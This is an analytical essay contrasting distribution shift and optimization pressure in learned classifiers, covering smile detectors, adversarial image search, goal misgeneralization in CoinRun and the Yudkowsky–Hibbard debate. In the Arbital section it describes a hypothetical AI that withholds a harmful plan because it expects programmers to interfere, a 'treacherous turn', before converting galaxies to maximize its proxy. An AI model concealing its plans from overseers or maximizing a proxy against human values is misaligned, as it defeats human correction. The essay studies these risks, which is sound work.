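# Distribution shift and optimization pressure: two ways a learned concept can fail

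## Learned concepts and the two ways they fail

A learned concept is a rule that a computer system acquires from examples and uses to classify or score things. Spam filters, programs that read medical scans, and models that score a chatbot's answers during its training all depend on learned concepts. The learned rule may differ from the one the designers intended, and the difference can go unnoticed as long as the system handles the kind of material it learned from.

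The difference shows up in two circumstances. Under *distribution shift*, the system receives new kinds of input, which nobody chose with its mistakes in mind. Under *optimization pressure*, some process selects inputs because the system scores them highly, and it can end up selecting those the system wrongly scores highly. A system can do well on unfamiliar inputs for years and still fail as soon as a person or program searches for the inputs it scores highest.

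### Learning from labeled examples

A neural network can be trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "smile". The designers gather photographs, and people label each one as a smile or a frown. Each of the many thousands of training steps computes the scores for a batch of photographs, measures how far they are from the human labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. The designers don't specify features such as lips or teeth, so the network can use any regularity in the pixels that separates the two groups, whether or not it has anything to do with smiling.

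Labels only partly determine what a model learns. For *Developing a Practical Smile Detector*, a draft of the 2009 journal paper *Toward Practical Smile Detection*, Whitehill, Littlewort and colleagues collected 63,000 photographs from personal web pages. Their labelers marked 45 percent as happy, 26 percent as not happy and 29 percent as unclear. The researchers left the unclear pictures out of both training and testing. That is sensible for a camera feature, but it left the detector with no labels showing where the edge of the concept lies. Many different functions agree on the clear cases but differ on the rest. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that a model flexible enough to fit any labels can match its training set perfectly without having found a pattern that holds elsewhere.

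### What a test score covers

Designers check for this by holding back some labeled photographs. They train the network on the rest, freeze its weights, and count its mistakes on the ones they held back. For this count to be meaningful, all the photographs, for both training and testing, must be drawn from one source, with no draw influencing another. Statisticians call such examples *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. The source is called the *training distribution*, written P here, and it gives the probability of drawing each possible photograph.

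Under the i.i.d. assumption, testing a network means estimating its average error. If it errs on 2 percent of 5,000 held-out photographs, its error rate over the whole of P is very likely between 1.6 and 2.4 percent. Course notes from Princeton University compare this uncertainty to the sampling error in an opinion poll. Both estimates apply only to the population sampled, so even a careful poll of voters in Ohio gives no margin of error for voters in Scotland. A low average error can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If the network is wrong on every example from a group that makes up 1 percent of P, those errors add only one percentage point to its overall error rate.

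The test score alone supports no firm conclusion about inputs from another source. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that any such conclusion requires an assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one. Glauner (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Smile Recognition*, reported 99.45 percent test accuracy for a deep network on one database of filmed faces, but that figure applies only to that database. An earlier system built by Whitehill and colleagues made errors on fewer than 5 percent of smile judgments on two standard laboratory datasets, but on almost 40 percent for photographs from the web.

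The score does not always fall, however. Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, trained a network on three of four public collections of facial expressions and tested it on the fourth. When they left out AffectNet, accuracy fell from 57.0 percent on held-out images from the training collections to 45.9 percent on AffectNet. With ExpW left out, it fell from 59.0 to 44.0. With RAF-DB it barely changed (59.0 to 60.1), and with Fer2013 it rose from 54.1 to 71.2. Some collections may contain more easy faces, as the researchers acknowledge. Even so, accuracy on the training collections alone was not enough to predict whether accuracy on the new one would be higher or lower.

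### Where the inputs come from

Let x be an input, here a picture. Let c be the *intended concept*, where c(x) is 1 if the designers would count x as a smile and 0 otherwise, even if they never labeled x. Let h be the *learned concept*, where h(x) is the network's score and a score above one half counts as "smile". The two classify some pictures differently, which is called *concept divergence*. Let D be the set of all such pictures. A held-out test estimates P(D), the probability that a picture from the training distribution is in D.

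Under distribution shift, the inputs come from a new distribution Q while the intended concept stays the same, which textbooks call covariate shift. Q may be nothing like P, but it does not depend on h, so a different network would receive the same pictures. The quantity of interest is Q(D), the share of the new inputs that the network gets wrong.

The old error rate limits the new one if no picture is more than k times as likely under Q as under P. Each error then contributes at most k times what it did before, so Q(D) is at most k times P(D). If k is 5, a network with a 1 percent error rate before the shift has an error rate of at most 5 percent after it. But if Q contains pictures that P could never have produced, no such k exists and this limit doesn't apply. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions a face detector that passed every benchmark but failed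 on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because the training data contained no such close-ups.

The same thing can happen to an agent that has learned a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that stay competent in a changed environment but pursue something other than what their training rewarded. For example, a game-playing agent runs to the end of the level and ignores a coin the experimenters have moved.

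Under optimization pressure, the inputs come from a distribution Q_h, which favors inputs that h scores highly. The subscript shows that the distribution depends on the network. In the most extreme case, a program searches for the single picture with the highest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a way to do this. It starts from a blank picture and adjusts the pixels, rather than the weights as in training, to raise the score for a chosen class, minus a penalty for extreme pixel values. Weaker forms of optimization include drawing several candidates and keeping the one that scores highest.

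Inputs can come to depend on h even if nobody writes a search program. Dive into Deep Learning gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this pattern, applicants start wearing Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy.

### How common the errors are, and whether one can be reached

Suppose a network scores one million photographs for smiles. Half show real smiles and score between 0.80 and 0.99. Ten others show a mask with painted teeth and score 0.999. A photograph picked at random will show a mask only once in 100,000 tries, but a program that picks the top-scoring photograph will always return a mask.

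If the masks are replaced with 10,000 photographs of grimaces, each with a score of 0.6, the network's error rate becomes a thousand times higher. Yet the program never returns a grimace, because every real smile scores higher than every grimace.

How common the errors are matters under distribution shift, whereas under optimization pressure it matters whether the search can reach an error that scores above the genuine cases. The direction of the error also matters. A real smile that scores 0.1 counts in full toward Q(D), but a search for high scores skips it, which does little harm if the search can find other smiles.

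The album also shows that optimization pressure can make a learned concept fail even on familiar kinds of pictures, since every photograph in it could have come from P. The held-out test went wrong because its arithmetic is valid only for pictures chosen without regard to the network's scores.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured both quantities on the same network, which classified handwritten digits with a test error of 0.94 percent. Their search repeatedly altered a population of images at random and kept the ones the network scored highest. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images for every digit that the network classified with at least 99.99 percent confidence but that no person would recognize as a digit.

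Their harder case was a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The same pixel-by-pixel method reached a median confidence of only 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations, though it passed 99 percent for 45 categories. When the researchers instead built the images with a generator that favors symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. The classifier and its errors were the same in both searches. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no high-scoring error exists, because a better search may find one.

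In practice, a strong search usually leaves the training distribution as well. Maximizing a classifier's score for "chair" tends to produce scattered spots instead of a chair, according to *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), because nothing in the procedure restricts the result to natural images. Partly for this reason, some writers use "distribution shift" for both situations. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) applies the term to any change that preserves an input's meaning, "random or adversarial". Under that usage, Q_h is also a shifted distribution. Reserving the term for a Q that does not depend on h makes it clearer which of the two quantities to measure.

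### A camera abroad and a machine that searches

Whitehill and colleagues had in mind, among other applications, a camera that takes the picture when people smile. Suppose a manufacturer trains the smile network on photographs from one country and sells the camera in another. Faces, lighting and posing habits differ there, so the camera may miss smiles or take pictures at the wrong moment. But the people being photographed did not adjust their expressions to suit the network, so the manufacturer can measure the problem by collecting a few hundred local photographs, having people label them, and counting the network's errors.

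Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Universality* that many widely used expression datasets consist disproportionately of Western and East Asian faces. To correct this, they assembled 23,934 video clips of African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian people. Their system recognized 82.3 percent of the happy expressions but only 42.5 percent of the disgusted ones, so smiles are probably among the expressions that a model can more reliably recognize in a new population. However, they trained a separate model for each group, so their scores for the four groups do not measure how well a model trained on one group works on another.

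A comparison by Whitehill and colleagues comes closer, although the shift is from laboratory to web and the detector uses simple image filters rather than a neural network. They trained one version on 623 laboratory images and another on 623 web photographs, then tested each on pairs of one smile and one non-smile. On web photographs, the laboratory version ranked the pair correctly 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 94.1 percent for the web version. On laboratory images, the web version scored 98.6 percent and the laboratory version 99.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lighting and faces varied far more in the web photographs, and moving from varied to uniform material reduced accuracy very little.

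The same network could also be connected to a machine that makes pictures, or arranges objects in front of a lens, and keeps whatever the network rates as most smiling. The machine may return a broad grin or something that is not a smile at all, and the manufacturer cannot tell which from the network's error count on holiday photographs.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, ran a search of this kind for small edits to a portrait that would change a smile classifier's answer. They passed each edit through an image generator so that the results still looked like photographs. The edits showed that high cheekbones and red cheeks made the classifier more likely to answer "smile". The researchers then tested it on a real person with high cheekbones who was not smiling. The classifier answered "smile", and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence.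 This test shows that such a search can lead to an error, but not how often the classifier errs across many people.

Networks are easier to fool about some concepts than others. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, trained networks to recognize 40 facial traits, such as wearing lipstick, and looked for tiny pixel changes that would reverse the answers. The answers were easier to reverse for some traits than for others, and further training did not make the networks harder to fool.

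### When the concept itself is the wrong target

A third failure can occur even when the network has learned its concept perfectly. Suppose h agrees with c on every possible picture, so that D is empty. The network then misjudges no smiles, whether the pictures come from a new country or from a search. The outcome may still be terrible if the designers wanted people to be happy but gave a powerful machine the aim of producing smiles. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes such a machine in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on AI. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it fixes human faces into permanent smiles.

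One can usually tell this failure from concept divergence by asking the designers to label the input. They will say that the painted mask is not a smile, so the network has misjudged it. But they may agree that the wired face is a smile and still be appalled by it. More labels would not help with the wired face, because labels can only bring h closer to c.

The answer depends on what the designers meant by their labels. If they used "smile" as shorthand for "this person is happy", then c excludes the wired face, and a network that accepts that face has diverged from the intended concept. We have to specify c before we can classify a given disaster as a failure of learning or a bad choice of target.

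## What the 2008 argument said and which route each passage uses

Yudkowsky's argument about smiling faces began as a criticism of a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a 2001 column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard considered how people could stay safe alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. He distrusted fixed rules of conduct, such as the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because rules are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them.

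Hibbard wanted to give the machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behavior caused it. The capable machines would also learn to predict people's happiness, and these predictions would serve as values too.

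The recognizer is the learned concept h, and the intended concept c is human happiness. Hard-wiring h stops it from learning, so it may later receive kinds of input that its training never covered. The capable machine then acts to raise h's score, which puts h under optimization pressure. A critic could attack the design on grounds of either distribution shift or optimization pressure.

Yudkowsky (2008) quoted the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft of the chapter on 4 June 2006. Hibbard objected by email the next day, and the two argued on public mailing lists until 15 June. Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories", posted on 24 August 2008,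 is a longer answer to Hibbard's first email.

### Tanks, weather and a change of context

Both the chapter and the essay tell a story about the US Army. Researchers collect 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon then tests the network on its own photographs and finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

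The tank example is a case of distribution shift. In the researchers' photographs, clouds and tanks always appear together, so a cloud detector and a tank detector give the same answer on every picture and P(D) is zero. If half of the Pentagon's pictures show tanks and the weather varies independently, the cloud detector gets half of them wrong. The researchers' photographs included no sunny tanks, so no multiple k limits the new error rate. Nobody at the Pentagon picked photographs to fool the network, and a different network would have received the same ones.

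The story is probably untrue, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes after investigating its history. Yudkowsky calls it a parable that may or may not be fact. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, found that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published nearly the same account twice in one year, once as a "legend" and once as fact, with no source either time. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Ed Fredkin claims to have started the story. By his account, a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier described a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin pointed out from the audience that the picture with tanks was sunny and the other one cloudy. In Yudkowsky's version the weather is reversed, and the tanks appear in the cloudy pictures.

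Removing the tank example would weaken the argument only slightly, because the smile detector illustrates the same point with real data. It did well on laboratory images and badly on web photographs.

Yudkowsky draws the general rule from the story that past success gives no statistical guarantee of future success if the training problems and the real ones differ even slightly in context. This is a little too strong, because when no input is more than k times as likely as it was in training, the new error rate is at most k times the old one. But the rule holds for the case Yudkowsky cares about, since no training photographs contained molecular smiley faces.

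The chapter applies the same idea to an AI that is becoming more capable. Yudkowsky warns that failures of this kind are especially dangerous because the system appears to work as long as the context stays fixed. The programmers test the AI while it is weaker than they are but rely on it once it is stronger.

### Two datasets

"Magical Categories" uses two lists to illustrate the problem. The training list contains three smiles, labeled positive, and eight negative items: frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The AI then becomes a superintelligence and "encounters" eleven new items, including one ordinary smile, two molecular smiley faces, frowns, cats, galaxies and nanofactories (machines that assemble objects from molecules).

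A rule that accepts only smiles on human faces and a rule that accepts anything smile-shaped both fit the training list perfectly, but they classify two of the eleven new items differently. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in the lists makes the designers' preferred rule the correct one. Which rule is correct depends on what the designers want, but the AI will adopt whichever rule its way of learning leads it to.

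"Encounters" describes distribution shift, and an earlier version of the example is even plainer. In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) described the danger as arising when the AI "enters a drastically different context". On this account, the AI happens to come across new items and misjudges two of them. The mistakes do no harm by themselves, since a program for sorting photographs would just put two odd pictures in the wrong album.

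However, molecular smiley faces don't occur naturally, so somebody has to build them, and the list also contains nanofactories that could. If the AI runs the factories and makes the faces because its recognizer scores them highly, the items come from Q_h and the example involves optimization pressure. Yudkowsky doesn't explain where the items come from, so the wording of the example supports the shift reading but doesn't rule out optimization pressure.

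### Counting the possible concepts

Yudkowsky counts the concepts a learner could choose from to show how little the labels narrow the choice. A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 pixels, each black or white, so there are 2^65536 possible images. A concept is a yes-or-no classification of every possible image, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts.

The same calculation is easier to follow with images of only four pixels. There are 16 such images and 2^16, or 65,536, possible concepts. If the designers label ten of the images, six remain unlabeled, so 2^6 = 64 concepts fit every label. For any unlabeled image, 32 of those concepts include it and 32 exclude it. More labels reduce the number of concepts that fit, but the remaining concepts are still evenly split on every unlabeled image.

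A learner can therefore infer nothing about new images from labels alone. It also needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the labels equally well. A network that favors simple or smooth patterns has such a bias. Yudkowsky claims that this preference may not match what the designers have in mind.

The count of possible concepts does not by itself show that a learner will fail, because it applies equally to learners that succeed. The digit classifier that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested had to choose from a comparably vast set of concepts, yet it classified nearly all its test images correctly, evidently because its inductive bias suited ordinary digits. Showing that a smile recognizer would accept molecular smiley faces requires evidence about the biases of actual learning methods, which the count does not supply.

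Both routes can cause a failure only if an unintended concept can also fit the labels, and the count establishes that this is possible. But it doesn't give the share of new inputs that a network would get wrong or the score that its worst mistakes would receive.

### Cases the labels never settled

Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to keep her alive. Yudkowsky uses the case to show that some questions can't be answered from any set of past examples. Suppose an AI studies pictures of people from Ancient Greece, labeled as living or dead. It could not learn from them whether ending Schiavo's life support is murder. Nobody in Ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in such a case did not affect the labels.

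The tank problem had a simpler remedy. The Pentagon knew which of its photographs showed tanks, so a few hundred labeled photographs would have exposed the fault and helped to repair it. But people disagree about the Schiavo case, and some have to work out a view they did not hold before. Until they do, there is no agreed c(x) to compare with h(x).

The case arose from medical technology, not from a search for inputs that a classifier scores highly, so it is closer to distribution shift than to optimization pressure. It also shows a problem with both routes. An answer can be called a mistake only if the intended concept covers the input, and for some inputs the designers have not yet formed a concept that does.

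Whether people count something as a smile may also depend on the task. Someone who classifies paintings may say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. The same person would reject a molecular smiley face as a goal for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that this is because people draw the boundary of "smile" with their own plans and values in mind, without noticing. They therefore underestimate how much a learner would have to pick up from the labels.

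### Passages that need an optimizer

In the chapter, Yudkowsky describes an AI that, while weak, can produce smiling faces only by doing the tasks people give it. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it may be able to get the same response from its recognizer by filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky describes the change as one of context, but the tiny faces would exist because the AI acts on the recognizer's scores instead of only using them to sort pictures.

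Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in 2003, which Hibbard quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). Yudkowsky wrote that a goal defined by expressions of happiness "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins." He added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight. An AI that behaves well for the second reason has a goal and a long-term plan for reaching it.

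Yudkowsky (2006) combines both routes in two sentences of an email dated 6 June. He first explains why the training data would have a gap: a young AI cannot tile the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that these are not smiles. He then says that the programmers' frowns would come too late, because they would be "outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces". This second point depends on optimization, because frowns can be outweighed only if the machine adds up scores and pursues the largest total.

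"Magical Categories" mentions the optimizer directly in a mocking recipe for safe AI. The recipe is to train a classifier by showing a neural network some good things and some bad things, then "Hook that up to an expected utility maximizer and you're done!" An expected utility maximizer chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average score, weighted by probability. Yudkowsky compares the recipe to training a network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and then using it to generate "winning" sequences. In both cases, a program has to construct something the classifier will approve.

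The remark about hydrogen atoms concerns Hibbard's revised design from 2004, in which people's agreement would teach the AI what counts as happiness. Yudkowsky predicts that the AI would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because "hydrogen atoms are easy to make". Ease of manufacture matters to a machine that tries to make as many high-scoring objects as its resources allow, but not to a classifier.

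Suppose the machine has resources R, and each object takes m of them to make and scores s. If the machine makes only one kind of object, its total score is R × s / m, so it will choose the kind with the highest score per unit of resources. Let a real smile score 0.99 and a molecular smiley face 0.6. The machine will make molecular faces if a real smile takes more than 1.65 times the resources, and the actual ratio would be enormous. In the album of a million photographs, grimaces that scored 0.6 did no harm because the program kept only the best picture, but a machine that maximizes a total can fail through errors that score well below the genuine cases.

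### The face wired into a smile

The essay's best-known image, a face wired into a permanent smile, belongs to neither route if the AI is meant to learn what a smile is. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI's concept covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, which leaves no error for the optimizer to exploit. But Hibbard's proposal was about happiness, and by that standard the wired face is an error that optimization pressure exposes.

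The chapter's categories suggest that concept divergence is its main objection. Yudkowsky separates philosophical failure, in which people choose the wrong thing to build, from technical failure, in which code does not do what its programmers think it does. He presents the molecular smiley faces as a technical failure. The wired face is an additional objection for readers who believe the technical problem has been solved.

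### Would a superhuman recognizer be fooled?

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that people able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that is more accurate than any human and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. In a public statement, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones. Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that an AI could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person.

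Yudkowsky replied that distinguishing two things is different from classifying them as the designers would. A program can distinguish two pictures by checking whether any pixels differ, but to decide which one counts as a smile, it needs a rule that the pictures don't contain. He then reversed the tank story by supposing that the researchers had wanted a cloud detector, used the same photographs and labels, and ended up with a network that recognized tanks. They would have called that network stupid for doing exactly what the army wanted in the original story. Even a planet-sized network would have no better way of determining which rule they intended.

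This resolves the contradiction, since a machine can know that two things differ and still score both highly. It does not show that Hibbard's recognizer would score molecular smiley faces highly, because designers who have thought of them can add them to the training data as negative examples, as Hibbard suggested. Yudkowsky answers this better in "Magical Categories", where he argues that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases a superintelligence could bring about.

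If "more accurate" means that the recognizer makes fewer mistakes than people do across a wide range of unfamiliar inputs, then Q(D) is small for that range and Hibbard's objection is a good answer to distribution shift. It doesn't answer optimization pressure, because a recognizer that errs once in a billion pictures still has errors that a search can find. A search quickly fooled the digit classifier despite its high accuracy.

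If the recognizer matches people's judgments on every possible input, D is empty and the objection answers both routes, but Hibbard has then assumed what is in dispute. On the narrowest reading, he assumes only that the recognizer is right about molecular smiley faces. That rules out Yudkowsky's example, but the machine could still find another input that the recognizer gets wrong.

Hibbard's stronger reply was to let the recognizer keep learning. On 7 June, he repudiated hard-wired recognition and referred Yudkowsky to the 2004 design. One part of that system would continually learn to recognize happiness, rewarded by people's agreement, and another would learn how to behave, rewarded by the happiness the first part recognized. On 15 June, he argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the human consensus, which is very clear that a molecular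 smiley face is not a human.

This is a real improvement against distribution shift. It is like a camera manufacturer continuing to collect labeled photographs from every country where it sells cameras. It works as long as the labels arrive before a mistake does lasting damage, but Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to act too quickly for that.

The new design has the same weakness to optimization pressure as the old one, because the AI can manufacture signs of agreement as well as smiles. Yudkowsky suggested tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" These speakers would exist only because the AI had a reason to make them, though one could also describe them as an unfamiliar input, since the part that detects agreement has never seen them.

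Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between Hibbard's two designs. The later design can learn from new cases, which would be an obvious difference if his objection were only about distribution shift. The dismissal makes more sense if he expected the machine to maximize whatever signal it receives. It is some of the strongest evidence that he had optimization pressure in mind as early as 2006.

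Hibbard was also thinking about optimizers, but in connection with the formula that combines different people's happiness. The 2001 column had already warned that a machine maximizing average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. In 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a design that counted the dead as maximally unhappy and gave unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed these measures as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". They protect the formula, but they don't stop a machine from exploiting errors in the recognizer that supplies its inputs.

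Part of the disagreement was over whether a machine that understands happiness would also pursue it, which is a separate question from whether its recognizer makes mistakes. In 2003, Hibbard argued that any truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness involves family, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* later returned to the debate with similar doubts about what "intelligence" means in such scenarios.

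### How Yudkowsky later classed the example

Yudkowsky later returned to the smile example on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, where he gave the optimizer a much larger role. The Arbital article *Context disaster* is about AI systems that behave well in development and badly afterwards. It opens with the i.i.d. argument from the tank story, but illustrates it with draws from two different barrels.

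The article then describes a hypothetical AI that programmers train to produce smiles. At first, the AI can make people smile only by doing its work well. It later discovers tickling, and the programmers change its goal to rule that out. After learning more about people, it predicts that heroin would produce even more of what it defines as happiness. It does not act on this because it expects the programmers to interfere. Eventually, it converts every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers that satisfy its definition using as few resources as possible.

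The article divides such failures into several classes, and the one that best fits molecular smiley faces is "more possibilities, more problems". Let U be the AI's goal and V what people truly value, with zero as the value of never switching the AI on. Let Π₁ be the plans available to the AI in development and Π₂ the larger set available later. The failure occurs when

E[V | the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected U] > 0

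E[V | the plan in Π₂ with the highest expected U] < 0

where E means the expected value. U is the same in both lines, and so is the rule for choosing a plan. Only the set of plans has grown. If the AI already knows during development that its long-term plan is bad by human standards, while the programmers still expect a good result, the article calls the case a "treacherous turn".

The article begins with balls drawn by chance from a new barrel and ends with an optimizer that searches for the plan with the highest U. It makes this difference explicit when it says it is "no coincidence" that molecular smiley faces are the most efficient way to make smiles, since extreme goals tend to have extreme solutions.

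Yudkowsky has also described the smile maximizer as an apparent case of Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of strong optimization to find places where a proxy overstates the true value. He calls it "apparent" because nobody had worked out exactly when the curse applies. Smiles and happiness show why this is difficult to work out. An AI that made people truly happy would produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though perhaps only one for every 10^30 it could have made, whereas an AI that made as many smiles as possible would produce hardly any happiness.

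### Which reading the text supports

Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments support the case for distribution shift. The tanks, the i.i.d. rule, the two datasets, the count of concepts and the Schiavo case all concern what a learner can infer from labeled examples. Yudkowsky stresses that the AI never saw a molecular smiley face during training, and describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a concept like "good". A reader of only these passages would expect the danger to come from unfamiliar inputs.

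The smiley-face passage can be read as a case of optimization pressure because the galaxy fills with smiley faces only if the AI searches for things that score well. Without an optimizer, the AI would only mislabel a few strange objects. Training the recognizer to reject molecular smiley faces wouldn't remove the danger, because the optimizer could look for the next easiest thing to make that scores well. "Magical Categories" mentions one candidate, a tiny agent with its happiness counter set to an enormous number.

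The text better supports the shift reading as an account of why the recognizer would be wrong, and Yudkowsky defends that step at length. In 2008 the optimizer appears as part of the design he criticizes, and neither the chapter nor the essay explains why a search for high scores would tend to pick out a recognizer's errors. The later Arbital writing explains this. Yet the predicted catastrophe needs the optimizer. A recognizer that copes well with unfamiliar inputs would therefore weaken the part of the argument that Yudkowsky spelled out, but it would not test the prediction itself.

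## Failure on new inputs that nobody searched for

The tank story illustrates a simple way distribution shift can make a learned concept fail. Two features of the input occur together throughout training, and the learner relies on whichever one its inductive bias makes easier. In a new setting, the two features no longer occur together.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A program learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, from two choices she has made. It scores each flight by adding up weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night, and looks for weights that put Alice's choice first both times. In one case, she chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop daytime flight costing 8.

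Alice dislikes all three features. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight, which give her flight a score of −10 and the others −12 and −13. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 also put her flight first, with a score of 9 while the others get 1 and 3, and they fit her other choice too. A program with those weights acts as if Alice likes expensive night flights. Her choices don't reveal the error because both times she took the only nonstop flight. If the program later has to choose between a cheap nonstop flight by day and an expensive one at night, it books the expensive one.

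Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to acquire the wrong rule when that rule uses simpler features or brings more frequent rewards. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma showing that if training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, it can produce an agent that pursues the wrong one on new inputs. The lemma doesn't estimate how often this happens.

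### How far the error rate can rise

Some shifts only change how common each kind of input is. Suppose 1 percent of a classifier's training photographs show night scenes, and the classifier misjudges a tenth of those but none of the daytime ones. Its overall error rate is 0.1 percent. A customer then uses it on photographs, half of which show night scenes. Night scenes are now 50 times as common, so the error rate rises 50-fold, to 5 percent.

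No shift of this size can do worse, because of the limit that applies when no input is more than k times as likely in use as in training:

Q(D) ≤ k × P(D)

The night scenes reach this limit because all the errors fall in the group that became more common. If they had all fallen in the daytime group, the same shift would have lowered the error rate. The limit doesn't apply to inputs that never occur in training, where the error rate can be anything up to 100 percent.

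An agent's moves affect what it sees next, so the bound is easiest to apply to whole game levels, which the designers sample before the agent acts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes training in which only a share α of the levels distinguishes the intended goal from an easier substitute. Scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can end with any agent whose average score is within ε of the best possible, it may end with this one when α is no larger than ε.

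Now suppose separating levels make up a share β of the levels in use, and the agent loses more than C on each of them by using the substitute. Its average loss is then more than β × C. If α is 0.1 percent and β is 100 percent, separating levels are 1,000 times as common as before, and the bound no longer rules out failure on every level.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Langosco and colleagues distinguish *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from capability failure, in which it gets stuck or moves at random.

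Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. In the first, the agent is heading for some goal, and the definition averages over the possible goals. In the second, the agent is a "device", a fixed table that turns each observation into a move, and the definition averages over the possible tables. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation. The researchers checked this on simulated paths through a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be was about eight million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the device explanation. The method gave only a 7 percent probability that an agent with a goal had produced a path that began with random wandering. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

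Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any learning system but requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. One of their examples shows why it matters to distinguish this failure from incompetence. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skillfully followed that partner and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

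The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

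It is less clear whether the agents ignored the coin completely. An agent running to the right will often hit a coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often it would miss an invisible one. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, they found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a third version in *CoinRun* and reported that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a script that only moved and jumped to the right. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits could explain the difference. All three results fit an agent that mostly runs to the right, but they also show that such an agent can collect more than half of the coins.

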